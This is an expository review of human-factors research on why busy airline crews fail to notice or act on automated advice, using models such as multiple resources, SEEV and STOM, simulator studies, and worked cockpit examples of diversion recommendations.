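# Why Busy Pilots Ignore Automated Advice, and Whether the Advice Should Show Its Reasoning

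## What pilots do at once and what automated advice asks of them

Automated systems on an airliner track its speed, height above the ground, engines and surrounding traffic, and send the crew messages when something needs attention. Some messages warn of a hazard, and others propose what to do about it. Crews do not always act on these messages. Psychologists and accident investigators have looked for the causes in the limits of human attention, how pilots rank their tasks and the quality of the advice. A related question is whether a system that proposes an action should also show its reasons, and when a busy crew could use them.

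### Three tasks and two pilots

Flight instructors teach pilots to "aviate, navigate, communicate", in that order of priority. Pilots first keep the aircraft under control, then work out where it is and take it where it should go, and then talk to air traffic control and anyone else who needs to know. The General Aviation Joint Steering Committee's *Fly the Aircraft First* (2015), a safety leaflet for American pilots, bases the order on accident data, which show that pilots have lost control and crashed after letting less essential tasks distract them. The committee accepts that a pilot who keeps to the order may answer a controller late, or not at all. *Emergency Communications*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, says that on an airliner "aviate" also covers checklist drills and, if needed, a rapid descent.

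Where automated advice falls in this order depends on what it concerns. A stall warning comes first because it concerns control of the aircraft. A suggestion to land somewhere else concerns navigation, so a crew struggling to keep the wings level is following its training when it leaves the suggestion unread.

Airline crews split the work between two pilots, a division the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out in *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)* (2015). The pilot flying manages the flight path and the aircraft's energy (its combined speed and height), stays engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on, and hands over control before taking up anything distracting. The pilot monitoring keeps track of the controller's instructions, watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. *Enhancing Pilot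 Monitoring*, a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), adds communication and support for decisions to these duties. The pilot monitoring would therefore normally handle a recommendation about where to land, and is also the pilot most likely to be in the middle of a radio exchange.

Crews have a rule for when one pilot ignores the other's advice. In an example from the FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017), guidance on cockpit procedures and monitoring, the pilot monitoring calls out that the aircraft is slightly above the correct descent path. If the pilot flying does not respond to two such calls in a row, and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring takes control and breaks off the landing. A system that only suggests an airport has no comparable way to step in when the pilot ignores it.

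### When the demands pile up

Workload is how much of an operator's limited mental capacity and time the current tasks demand. The psychologist Christopher Wickens described these limits more exactly in two models, the multiple resource model of how tasks interfere with each other and the SEEV model of where people look. Workload varies a good deal within a single routine flight, and abnormal weather or a malfunction increases it, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot Workload* (2024).

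The approach to landing is one such peak. The crew is slowing the aircraft, extending flaps and landing gear, following a changing clearance and running checklists, with less and less height to correct a mistake. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, an article on how crews manage concurrent tasks, cites a DC-9 that landed in Houston with its wheels up. The crew had never switched the hydraulic pumps to the right setting, so the gear stayed up. They were preoccupied with an unstable approach and did not realize what had happened.

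A change of route also adds work. Dismukes and Nowinski, in *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error* (2007), describe a first officer who has to reprogram the flight management system, the computer that holds the route, while the aircraft is taxiing to a newly assigned runway. The first officer is also supposed to be checking the captain's taxiing and handling the radio. The first officer can finish a change of a few keystrokes in one go, but has to switch between a longer one and the other tasks, and can easily become absorbed in the computer.

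Equipment failures take up crews' attention in the same way. The standard example is the L-1011 airliner that crashed in December 1972. Its crew was dealing with a faulty landing gear light and did not notice that someone had accidentally disconnected the autopilot.

Crews and airlines try to move work out of the busy periods. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), pilots who monitor well put off other tasks when errors are most likely, and brief the approach during a quieter part of the flight. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, wants both pilots to attend to the flight path in critical phases. At other times, one of them may do a task such as getting weather information. One airline described in the FAA's 2017 guidance used to require pilots to make an announcement to passengers when the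 aircraft passed through 10,000 feet. The airline dropped the rule after realizing that it took one pilot's attention off the flight just when controllers were likely to assign new altitudes and radio frequencies.

Diversion recommendations can't be neatly scheduled, because the storms and failures that create the need for another airport also create the workload that makes it hard for pilots to use the advice.

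### Alerts, recommendations and instructions

How much a message requires of the crew depends on its type. An alert signals that a hazard may exist but doesn't specify a response. A low-airspeed caution, for example, warns the crew that the aircraft is too slow, and they must work out the response from training or a checklist. A recommendation proposes an action that the crew can accept or reject, such as diverting to a particular airport. An instruction gives the crew an action they are expected to carry out, as when TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend.

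Regulators use "alert" more broadly. In the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for aircraft manufacturers, the word covers any cockpit indication meant to draw attention to an abnormal condition and identify it, and it takes in resolution advisories too. The FAA ranks alerts by urgency:

- A warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and an immediate response.
- A caution requires immediate awareness and a response later.
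- An advisory requires awareness and may require a response later.

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, while an advisory normally uses one. Despite its name, a resolution advisory is among the most urgent warnings and does not belong to the "advisory" level, which is the lowest.

Recommendations leave the operator the most choice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a proposed framework for human oversight, lists what an air traffic controller might do with one: accept it, override it, modify it, check it with a pilot or supervisor, or switch off the function that produced it and return to manual procedures. Each option takes thought, and some require a conversation. A pilot responding to a resolution advisory has a much simpler task but far less time.

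Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built a tool that recommends airports for diversions and tested it in a flight simulator with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The tool ran on a tablet next to the simulator. It scored each nearby airport on criteria such as remaining fuel, runway and weather, added up the weighted scores, and marked up to three airports as recommended. Failing a criterion lowered an airport's score more than meeting it comfortably raised it. Colored highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or missed.

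### From message to action

Suppose a crew of two is descending toward its destination in bad weather. The first officer is flying, and the captain is monitoring and working the radio. The controller issues a new heading and a lower altitude. While the captain is reading them back, a tablet like the one in the German study recommends a different airport. The crew continues to the original destination.

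The crew would have had to complete five steps for the recommendation to change the flight, and they could have stopped at any of them.

| Step | What it takes here | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The captain sees the recommendation during the radio exchange | Neither pilot notices it |
| Understand | The captain grasps that the system proposes diverting now, and where | The captain misreads it, for example as routine weather information |
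| Judge | The crew decides whether the other airport is the better choice | The crew discounts the system because of its record, or declines this proposal for a reason |
| Give up or suspend another task | The captain leaves the arrival preparations to deal with a diversion | The crew puts the recommendation off and may never return to it |
| Act | The crew tells the controller, enters the new route and flies it | The crew carries out the diversion late or wrongly |

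*The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents* (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019) describes a similar sequence for alerts, in which the crew turns its attention to the signal, understands it, identifies the right actions, prioritizes them and carries them out. The paper assumes that a right response exists, so it classifies a crew's choice not to make that response as a violation. This category includes both crews that underestimated the risk and crews that took the alert for a nuisance. The classification does not suit recommendations, because a pilot is entitled to refuse a recommendation and the reasons for refusing matter.

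There are four possible explanations in this sequence for why a crew did not follow the advice. The crew may not have noticed the recommendation. It may have noticed it, put it off until after the radio call, and then forgotten it. It may have discounted the message without looking closely because earlier ones from the same system had been wrong or pointless. Or the captain may have considered the proposed airport and rejected it for a reason, perhaps that other aircraft were already heading there. A crew that misreads a message or botches a diversion has also failed, but it has not ignored the advice in the usual sense.

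The steps do not always come in this order. Checking a proposed airport takes time and attention, so the captain may have to suspend another task before judging the recommendation as well as after accepting it. The explanations can also combine. For example, a crew may put off a message more readily because it expects little from the system.

All four look the same from outside the cockpit because the aircraft continues to its original destination, but they call for different remedies. A louder chime might help a captain who missed the message but would only irritate one who had read and rejected it. Showing reasons next to the recommendation could help a captain who doubted it, provided the captain had seen it and had a few seconds to read.

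### Compliance, reliance and safety

Research on alarms separates two ways of depending on a system. Compliance is acting on the system's advice, as when a pilot climbs because the ground proximity system sounds. Reliance is trusting the system's silence, as when a pilot stops checking the aircraft's height because the system is quiet. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, describes compliance as a tendency to take the action that an alert cues, and reliance as a tendency to hold off as long as no alert comes.

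In studies of AI advice, "reliance" instead means depending on the system's output, and "overreliance" means following advice that is wrong. Because advice can be wrong, the compliance rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose that a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and that two crews each follow 90, for a compliance rate of 90 percent. A crew that rejects exactly the ten bad recommendations makes no errors, while a crew that rejects ten good ones makes twenty, because it also follows the ten bad ones.

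Agreement with a recommendation also does not prove that it had any influence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool favored Casablanca. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight whose version of the tool had no AI support and displayed the same airport data without recommendations or highlights.

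Another scenario shows how following advice can do harm. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that Hamburg, their destination, had closed because of a power outage. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which was already filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. The tool did not consider this traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that the AI took no account of anything missing from its table. Six of the eight pilots who used the version built around recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI support. With groups this small, the sixfold difference is very uncertain (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39). The pilots were also under no time pressure, so the result does not show what a crew in a busy descent would do. The two pilots in the recommendation group who avoided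 Hanover had ignored the tool's suggestions and worked out their own options.

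## The view that advice is not noticed

Pilots cannot act on a recommendation they do not notice. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which pilots faced unexpected events, such as a warning light, a severe weather alert on the instrument panel or another aircraft on the runway. On average, the pilots missed 32 percent of these events, with higher rates during approaches (39 percent) and in cruise (47 percent). They missed 39 percent of events inside the cockpit and 29 percent of those outside the windows.

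An earlier surprise put pilots on guard for later events outside the windows. They missed half of the events that came as a complete surprise and 23 percent of those that followed an earlier one. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41 percent in both cases. The researchers had not expected this, and they suspect that other differences between the pooled studies hid the benefit of an earlier surprise.

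On this view, the captain in the bad-weather descent never noticed the recommendation, so never weighed it against the radio call. Reading back the clearance left the captain no capacity to take in other speech or text, nothing drew the captain's eyes to the tablet, and even a chime might have gone unheard. The remedy would then be to change when, where and how the message appears, not to show reasons with it.

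### How tasks compete for attention

*Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (Wickens, 2008) describes a comparison of more than 50 studies, which found that people managed two tasks better when the tasks used different mental structures. In such pairs, one task could become harder without harming the other. Psychologists had previously treated attention first as a single channel that handles one thing at a time, and then as a single pool of mental effort. Neither account explained why some pairs of tasks go together much better than other pairs of similar difficulty.

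The multiple resource model that came out of this work has four dimensions:

- **Stage of processing.** Perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code.** Spatial material, such as the aircraft's position, draws on different resources from words.
- **Channel.** Seeing and hearing draw on different resources. This division applies only to perception.
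- **Type of vision.** Focal vision, mostly at the center of gaze, reads text and recognizes symbols. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and picks up orientation and movement.

Wickens chose divisions of mental resources that match both brain anatomy and the choices designers face, such as whether to use speech or text. Using separate resources reduces interference but does not eliminate it. For example, a person who listens to one message while reading another still has to process two sets of words.

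In the simplest version of the calculation, an analyst rates each task 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, then adds one point for each dimension on which the tasks overlap. The total runs from 0 to 8. Horrey and Wickens, in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness* (2003), use a finer method with eight resources: focal vision, ambient vision, spatial hearing, speech perception, spatial thought, verbal thought, manual response and spoken response. It has four steps:

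1. Rate how much of each resource each task needs, from 0 upward.
2. Add up the ratings of both tasks to get the total demand.
3. Take every pairing of a resource that one task needs with a resource that the other needs, look up its value in a conflict matrix, and add the values. They run from 0.2, the basic cost of doing two things at once, to 1.0 for things nobody can do together, such as speaking two replies.
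4. Rescale demand and conflict so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the combinations under comparison, and add the two.

This method can help a designer decide whether a system should speak or write its recommendation. Suppose hand-flying needs focal vision, ambient vision, spatial thought and manual response, each rated 1, as Horrey and Wickens rated driving on a straight rural road. Radio talk needs speech perception, verbal thought and spoken response. A spoken recommendation needs speech perception and verbal thought, and a written one needs focal vision and verbal thought. Each of these demands is also rated 1, so the spoken and written recommendations are equally demanding in themselves.

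In the published matrix, listening conflicts less with hand-flying than reading does, at 1.7 (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2) compared with 2.5 (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.4). Understanding the words adds 2.2 (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4) in both cases. Reading conflicts less with radio talk, at 1.1 (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2) compared with 1.9 (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4) for listening, and understanding the words adds 2.1 (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6) to each.

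| Ongoing task | Recommendation | Demand | Conflict | Interference after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying | Spoken | 6 | 3.9 | 1.47 |
| Hand-flying | Written | 6 | 4.7 | 2.00 |
| Radio talk | Spoken | 5 | 4.0 | 0.53 |
| Radio talk | Written | 5 | 3.2 | 0.00 |

The zero marks the lowest interference of the four combinations, so some interference may remain. The simplest version of the calculation ranks speech and text in the same way for each task. Speech suits the first officer, who is flying, and text suits the captain at the radio, so no single format is best for the whole crew. Verbal thought accounts for roughly half or more of the conflict in every row, and switching between speech and text does not change that part.

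The numbers rest on an analyst's judgment and are meant for comparing designs. They cannot show whether a particular workload is acceptable, or which of two competing tasks will suffer. Horrey and Wickens tested the method on 25 people in a driving simulator, who read back phone numbers that they either heard or saw on one of two displays. Predicted interference accounted for 85 percent of the variation in how much driving slowed the read-back. It also accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how much the read-back slowed reactions to road hazards, though that figure rests on only three averaged data points. For lane keeping, the figure was 2 percent, because the drivers had protected their steering and let their performance on the other tasks drop. A pilot who puts flying first would presumably do the same and handle the message less well.

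A cockpit experiment supports the prediction for hand-flying. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology* (2003), Wickens, Goh and colleagues had 12 instrument-rated pilots fly a simulator while receiving traffic and flight information by voice, on a display or both ways. The display modestly reduced performance because the pilots had to look down at it, and giving the information both ways did not help.

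The four dimensions don't include the distance between displays. El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues (2025) studied that distance alongside resource conflict and task priority in *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR*. This distance matters a great deal for a tablet at the side of the cockpit, because text interferes little with a radio call but is useless until the captain looks at it.

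### Where pilots look

Wickens's second model, SEEV, estimates how strongly each part of the cockpit attracts the next glance. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, a paper that Wickens co-wrote, state it as a weighted sum:

P(A) = sS − efEf + exEx + vV

P(A) stands for the probability of looking at area A. The capitalized terms describe the area, and the lower-case letters s, ef, ex and v are weights that set how much each term counts. Gore and colleagues score the terms as follows:

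- **S, salience**, is how much an event stands out. A change without any brightening scores 1, a change with brightening 2, a change of position with brightening 3, and flashing 4. A display with no event on it has no salience.
- **Ef, effort**, is the angle from the point where the eyes now rest, divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. It is the only term that lowers the total.
- **Ex, expectancy**, is how often the pilot expects something new in the area. It scores 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1. An altimeter unwinding at a steady rate scores 0, because the pilot can predict it.
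- **V, value**, is the importance of looking there. The analyst multiplies the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it, and adds up the results.

Wickens and colleagues describe the same weighted sum in their paper on missed events, but base salience mainly on contrast with the background rather than on the four-step scale.

Suppose a pilot is looking at the engine display when a diversion recommendation appears on a tablet. The flight instruments are 18 degrees away and the tablet is 63 degrees away. The pilot considers flying the aircraft and choosing an airport equally important, so each area gets a value of 0.5. In turbulence the flight instruments change constantly, so their expectancy is 1. The tablet seldom shows anything new, so its expectancy is 0.333. The text appears without any brightening, so its salience is 1. All the weights are 1.

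| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight instruments | 0 | −0.20 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 1.30 |
| Tablet | +1.00 | −0.70 | +0.33 | +0.50 | 1.13 |

The flight instruments have the highest total, although the pilot considers the message just as important. (The totals rank the areas and are not literal probabilities, since they can exceed 1.) If the tablet lit up when the message appeared, its total would rise to 2.13, easily the highest. Moving the tablet to within 18 degrees of the pilot's gaze would raise its total to 1.63 without any extra brightness. The ranking also depends on the weights. If salience had half the weight, even a tablet that lit up would total only 1.13 and would not rank first.

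SEEV has done well at predicting where pilots look. According to Wickens and colleagues, it accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in how pilots of light aircraft divided their looking time, and for 75 percent in a Boeing 747 simulator. SEEV only predicts where people look, and Wickens has a separate model, STOM, to predict which task an overloaded person does next.

Wickens and colleagues predicted misses by adding an event that the simulated eye has to find. The eye makes two fixations a second, and the event counts as missed if the eye has not reached it within 7.5 seconds. Across six conditions, the predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. The researchers also used the model to estimate the effect of future cockpit procedures. It predicted that pilots who had to monitor a display of nearby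 traffic would miss 52 percent of highly surprising events outside, or 83 percent if an engine failed at the same time. Both estimates assume a single pilot.

The researchers chose the limit of 7.5 seconds because it fitted the data, and acknowledge that it has no other firm basis. The limit suits a light that needs immediate attention, but a diversion recommendation may stay on the tablet for several minutes. The captain could easily overlook it during the radio call and see it at the next glance. SEEV therefore predicts a delay in noticing lasting text more readily than a complete miss. A second pilot may also notice the message, though this is less likely if both pilots are listening to the same controller.

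### Attentional tunneling

SEEV assumes that pilots keep scanning. In attentional tunneling, a person stays with one display or task longer than its importance justifies and neglects the others. The concern is greatest with "tunnel" (or "highway-in-the-sky") displays, which show the planned route over a picture of the terrain as a chain of boxes that the pilot steers through. In the pooled studies, pilots using such a display missed 55 percent of highly surprising events outside the aircraft, compared with 33 percent without one.

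Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), expected the same effect inside the cockpit and found the reverse. They tested 40 instrument-rated pilots, who averaged 430 flying hours, in a simulated light aircraft. Each pilot flew three eight-minute curved approaches. Half the pilots had a tunnel display, and the other half followed heading and altitude commands written on a panel. On the third approach, a storm on the map in the corner of the display changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilot had to choose between a short route and a detour. The storm moved too slowly for anyone to see the turn as it happened. For half of the pilots, a controller also mentioned the storm. The study also varied the storm's severity, which left only five pilots in each combination of conditions.

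Asked afterwards, 60 percent of the pilots with the tunnel display said that they had noticed the change, compared with 20 percent of the others. (The researchers did not count pilots who noticed the weather only after the controller's call.)

| Display | Storm shown on the map only | Controller also mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 40% noticed | 80% noticed |
| Written commands | 0% noticed | 40% noticed |

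The tunnel also made flying much easier. Pilots who used it strayed from the planned path by 15 meters on average, compared with 203 meters for the others. Iani and Wickens think the easier flying left pilots more capacity to watch the map, which outweighed any attention the tunnel drew away from it. They add that the storm was shown inside the cockpit and that watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, whereas the events in earlier studies happened outside and came as a complete surprise.

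A diversion tablet falls between the two cases. Its message is inside the cockpit and concerns something the crew should be watching, but unlike the storm, it isn't on the display the pilot is flying by. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that tunneling could make pilots miss a tablet's message. It shows that an absorbing display doesn't necessarily cause tunneling, and that reducing the work of flying can help pilots notice other things.

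Iani and Wickens point out that the idea of tunneling also risks circular reasoning. If researchers call a display compelling because pilots won't leave it, they cannot then explain why pilots stay by saying the display is compelling. *Executive Control*, a chapter in a textbook on applied attention theory, accepts that absorbing tasks resist interruption but notes that researchers have struggled to capture the effect in experiments.

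### Alarms that go unheard

Sound reaches pilots whichever way they are facing, so designers rely on it for urgent alerts. But people absorbed in a task can fail to perceive a sound they would otherwise hear easily. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness.

In the experiment closest to real flying, Dehais and colleagues studied 14 pilots making landings in a simulator. *The unnoticed zoo* (Utz, Knauss and Carbon, 2022) reports that an alarm sounded while the pilots were dealing with wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Eight of the 14 did not detect it, and seven of those eight continued the landing when they should have broken it off. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 33 to 79 percent. The experiment does show that pilots can miss an alarm despite their flying experience.

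*The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2016) examined what kind of load causes the misses. Twenty university students, none of them described as controllers, did a simplified air traffic control task. They steered one or two aircraft along a corridor on the screen, calculating the headings mentally. The second aircraft raised the cognitive load, the amount of thinking required. The perceptual load, the amount there was to look at, depended on whether a few other aircraft or as many as 21 surrounded the corridor. The students had to click on any of these surrounding aircraft that showed a visual warning. At the same time, they heard a tone about every four seconds. A fifth of the tones were a higher-pitched "alarm," and the students had to press a button whenever they heard one.

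The students missed 29 percent of the alarms when they steered one aircraft and 46 percent when they steered two. The number of surrounding aircraft made no significant difference. The tones were easy to hear, since the students missed only 2 percent when they only listened. False alarms did not increase with cognitive load, which suggests that the students had not begun to confuse the two tones.

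The mental arithmetic seems to have mattered most. In an earlier version of the task, the system worked out the headings and participants steered only one aircraft. They missed about 6 percent of the alarms, even under high load. In the new version, where they worked out the headings themselves, they missed 29 percent with one aircraft. This fits the multiple resource model, in which hearing and vision use separate mental resources but listening still interferes with thinking.

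Some of the students may have heard the tones but ignored them. A miss meant only that the student had not pressed the button. The score on the screen counted steering errors and missed visual warnings, but not the tones. The second aircraft always arrived halfway through a scenario, so tiredness could have contributed to the higher rate. The students' pupils were smaller just before the alarms they missed, which Causse and colleagues interpret as a brief lapse of attention. Brain recordings are another way to study whether people hear the alarms they don't respond to.

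If a shortage of mental capacity causes the misses, increasing that capacity should reduce them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, tested this in two experiments on students who were not pilots. The students looked at a picture of an airliner's flight display for three seconds and used a complicated set of rules to decide whether to land. On a fifth of the trials, they also had to report a short alarm that sounded over background noise.

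The first experiment, with 84 students, compared alarm detection with several tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. In one test, students tracked a series of letters they heard and a series of positions they saw, and had to spot when either matched the item two steps back. Students who did well on this test also tended to detect a larger share of the alarms (a correlation of 0.45). Simple memory span for letters or positions showed no such straightforward relationship. Detection seemed to depend on control over several streams of information, which is close to what a crew needs during an approach.

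In the second experiment, Zhu and colleagues divided 90 students into three groups of 30 for 12 working days. One group trained on a version of the two-stream memory task after 20 minutes of weak electrical stimulation over the right side of the forehead. Another did the same training after sham stimulation, and the third had real stimulation without the full training. Only the first group detected significantly more alarms afterwards, and its false alarms also fell. For the share of alarms detected, the difference in improvement among the groups had a partial eta squared of 0.155, and researchers commonly treat 0.14 as large.

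The group with training and sham stimulation improved on the memory task but not at detecting alarms, so better working memory alone was not enough. The experimenters knew who was getting real stimulation, and they tested students in a laboratory, not pilots in flight. The result offers some support for the idea that capacity limits detection, but it is far too weak to justify stimulating pilots' brains.

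### Too much to see, too much to do, too little to do

Extra aircraft on the screen did not cause more misses, a result that bears on a longer dispute over whether demanding tasks make people miss sounds. An influential experiment by Macdonald and Lavie had found that a harder visual task could make people miss a tone. According to Utz and colleagues, 21 of 28 people reported the tone when the visual task was easy, and only seven did when it was hard. Murphy and colleagues then found no effect of perceptual load in four experiments on hearing. They suggested that some hearing capacity stays in reserve as an early-warning system.

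These results may conflict less than they appear to. Macdonald and Lavie had people compare lines of slightly different lengths, and Causse and colleagues think this required mental effort as well as looking. Murphy and colleagues also varied the load on hearing rather than on vision, as Macdonald and Lavie had done. The safer conclusion is that a crowded display alone does not stop pilots from hearing an alarm. They are more likely to miss one because they are working something out, which crews do a lot while preparing for a diversion.

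People also miss things when they have little to do. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 non-pilots land a simulated aircraft twice. One group flew by hand, another steered while automation controlled the speed, and a third only monitored the automation. About ten seconds before the end of the first landing, a truck moved onto the runway. During the second landing, another aircraft flew across the runway.

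| Group | Missed the truck | Missed the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Flew by hand | 75% | 70% |
| Steered only | 50% | 35% |
| Monitored only | 85% | 45% |

The people who only monitored reported the lowest workload on the first landing and missed the truck most often. They had attention to spare but were not using it to watch the runway. The questions after the first landing alerted everyone to what they might have missed. On the second landing, the monitoring group put in more effort and cut its misses almost in half, while the group flying by hand barely improved. A lack of spare attention can explain why people flying by hand missed the truck, but not why the monitoring group missed it on the first landing. A crew that overlooks a recommendation in quiet cruise may benefit more from a reason to check the tablet than from a lighter workload.

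### Louder and brighter alerts

Making a signal louder or brighter does not always help people notice it, so doing this to advice may not stop pilots from missing it. Utz and colleagues describe an experiment by Wayand and colleagues in which people watched a video of a ball game while a woman walked into the scene and scraped her nails on a chalkboard. Forty-four percent noticed neither the sight nor the sound, and strengthening or removing the scraping noise made no difference.

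When a pilot does notice a signal, it can pull attention away from something more important. Wickens calls this auditory preemption when the signal is a sound, and gives it as one reason people do not divide their attention optimally. Earlier studies cited by Iani and Wickens found that radio calls displaced navigation tasks that should have come first. In the SEEV example, the pilot looks next at the tablet that lights up instead of the flight instruments, which could be dangerous at low altitude.

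In 1987 an airliner crashed after takeoff from Detroit, killing more than 100 people. According to *Executive Control*, the pilots had noticed a request from air traffic control and interrupted their preparations to deal with it, then missed the step of setting the flaps when they returned to the checklist. A diversion message that is hard to miss could interrupt a checklist in the same way.

Placing the advice where pilots are already looking avoids the noise, but it can also make them miss other things. A head-up display shows information on a transparent screen in the pilot's view through the windshield. In the studies pooled by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed 36 percent of unexpected events outside with a head-up display and 27 percent without one. The display also didn't significantly help pilots notice events inside the cockpit, although none of those events appeared on the display.

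Sound does not always disrupt a pilot's other tasks. In Iani and Wickens's experiment, the controller's call raised the share of pilots who avoided the risky route from 25 to 55 percent, without making them fly less accurately. But the call also stated the danger in words, while the map showed only a slow drift, so a clear written warning might have worked as well.

When the storm was serious, the controller told the pilots that it was on the approach path and instructed them to take the other route. Eight of the ten pilots who received this call complied. Iani and Wickens assume that the other two treated the instruction as advice.

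## The view that advice is noticed but put off

A pilot who has noticed a recommendation still has to find time to consider it. Weighing up another airport is a task in itself, on top of flying, using the radio and working through the checklists. On this view, the captain in the bad-weather descent meant to return to the message after the radio call, but either other tasks kept coming first or the captain forgot about it.

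The multiple resource model covers tasks that people do at the same time, while the strategic task overload management model (STOM) covers moments when a person can do only one task and the others must wait. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) describes STOM as modeling which task the person chooses, but not how fast or how well they do it.

### Stay or switch

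STOM treats a busy period as a series of small decisions:

1. The person is doing one task, the ongoing task, while others wait.
2. The person either stays with the ongoing task or leaves it. Before anything else counts, the odds are about 60 to 40 in favor of staying.
3. The ongoing task's own attributes shift those odds. An important or interesting task is harder to leave.
4. If the person leaves, the waiting tasks compete. A task is more attractive if it has high priority, is interesting, has a salient signal and is easy.
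5. The chosen task becomes the ongoing task, and the cycle starts again.

The attributes come largely from SEEV, but they apply to tasks instead of areas to look at. Priority is how important the job or the instructions make a task, and interest is how engaging the person finds it. The two can conflict, as when a driver follows a phone conversation and misses a hazard on the road. Salience is highest for a task signaled by sound, lower for one that appears on a screen, and lowest for one the person has to remember.

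In their 2015 paper, Wickens and colleagues based these steps on a meta-analysis of 31 experiments. The tendency to stay has the firmest support. The 25 estimates of it average 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 58 to 62. In many of these experiments, the researchers had asked people to do two simple tasks equally often and in random order, which would mean switching half the time. Eleven experiments offered a choice between an easier and a harder task, and people chose the easier one 63 percent of the time. Only three studies dealt with priority and one with interest, so Wickens and colleagues could give the direction of those effects but not their size.

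The general reluctance to switch tasks cannot by itself explain a long delay. Most of the experiments measured choices a second or less apart, and in the model the shortest time a person spends on a task is about 0.7 seconds. If each choice were independent, with a 0.6 chance of staying, the chance of staying through ten choices, or seven seconds, would be less than 1 percent (0.6 to the tenth power). If a pilot puts off a recommendation for several minutes, its attributes must make it less attractive than the competing tasks.

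### A recommendation in the queue

Suppose a pilot flying alone is steering by hand through turbulence. A controller calls with a new altitude, and at the same moment a tablet silently recommends another airport. The original version of STOM gives the attributes of a waiting task equal weight:

Attractiveness = priority + interest + salience − difficulty

The ratings below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and are only illustrative. Hand-flying has no salience rating because a pilot who is already flying needs no signal to start.

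| Task | Priority | Interest | Salience | Difficulty | Attractiveness | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hand-flying | 5 | 3 | – | 4 | ongoing | 60% |
| Answer the controller | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 26% |
| Evaluate the recommended airport | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 14% |

The last column gives staying the basic 60 percent and divides the remaining 40 percent between the other two tasks in proportion to their attractiveness. This is a simplification, because the importance of flying would raise the 60 percent and leave less for the other two. The radio call gets a larger share than the recommendation, even though the choice of airport matters more, because the call is loud and easy to answer.

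A designer could raise the recommendation's attractiveness to 7 by adding a chime that increased its salience to 4, or by simplifying the message to cut the difficulty to 2. Making both changes would raise it to 9, level with the radio call. Giving the pilot more to read would make the recommendation less attractive.

After answering the controller, the pilot has to set the new altitude and start a checklist, and can put off the recommendation again at each new task. Short, familiar tasks keep coming up during a descent, and the pilot can choose any of them over a difficult comparison of airports.

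### Tests on simulated cockpit tasks

Researchers have tested STOM mainly on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer simulation that puts four cockpit-like tasks on one screen. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target, respond when lights or gauges leave their normal state, and pump fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level. They also listen for radio calls and retune a radio only when a call is for their own aircraft. The battery requires no knowledge of flying.

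In *Workload overload modeling*, Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014) let people switch freely among the four tasks and found that they switched less when the work was harder. In *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016) reported that people are less likely to start a hard task, but also less likely to leave it once they have started. A pilot might therefore put off comparing airports and then, having begun, neglect the flying to finish the comparison.

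Zabala (2020) repeated the test in *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking* and did not find the same pattern. The study had 27 students instead of the planned 80 because of the pandemic. When the joystick task became harder, the students switched to it more often, about 24 times in ten minutes compared with 20. This may be because a marker that drifts faster needs correcting more often. Flying by hand in turbulence also requires frequent corrections, so a pilot could keep switching back to it from the tablet.

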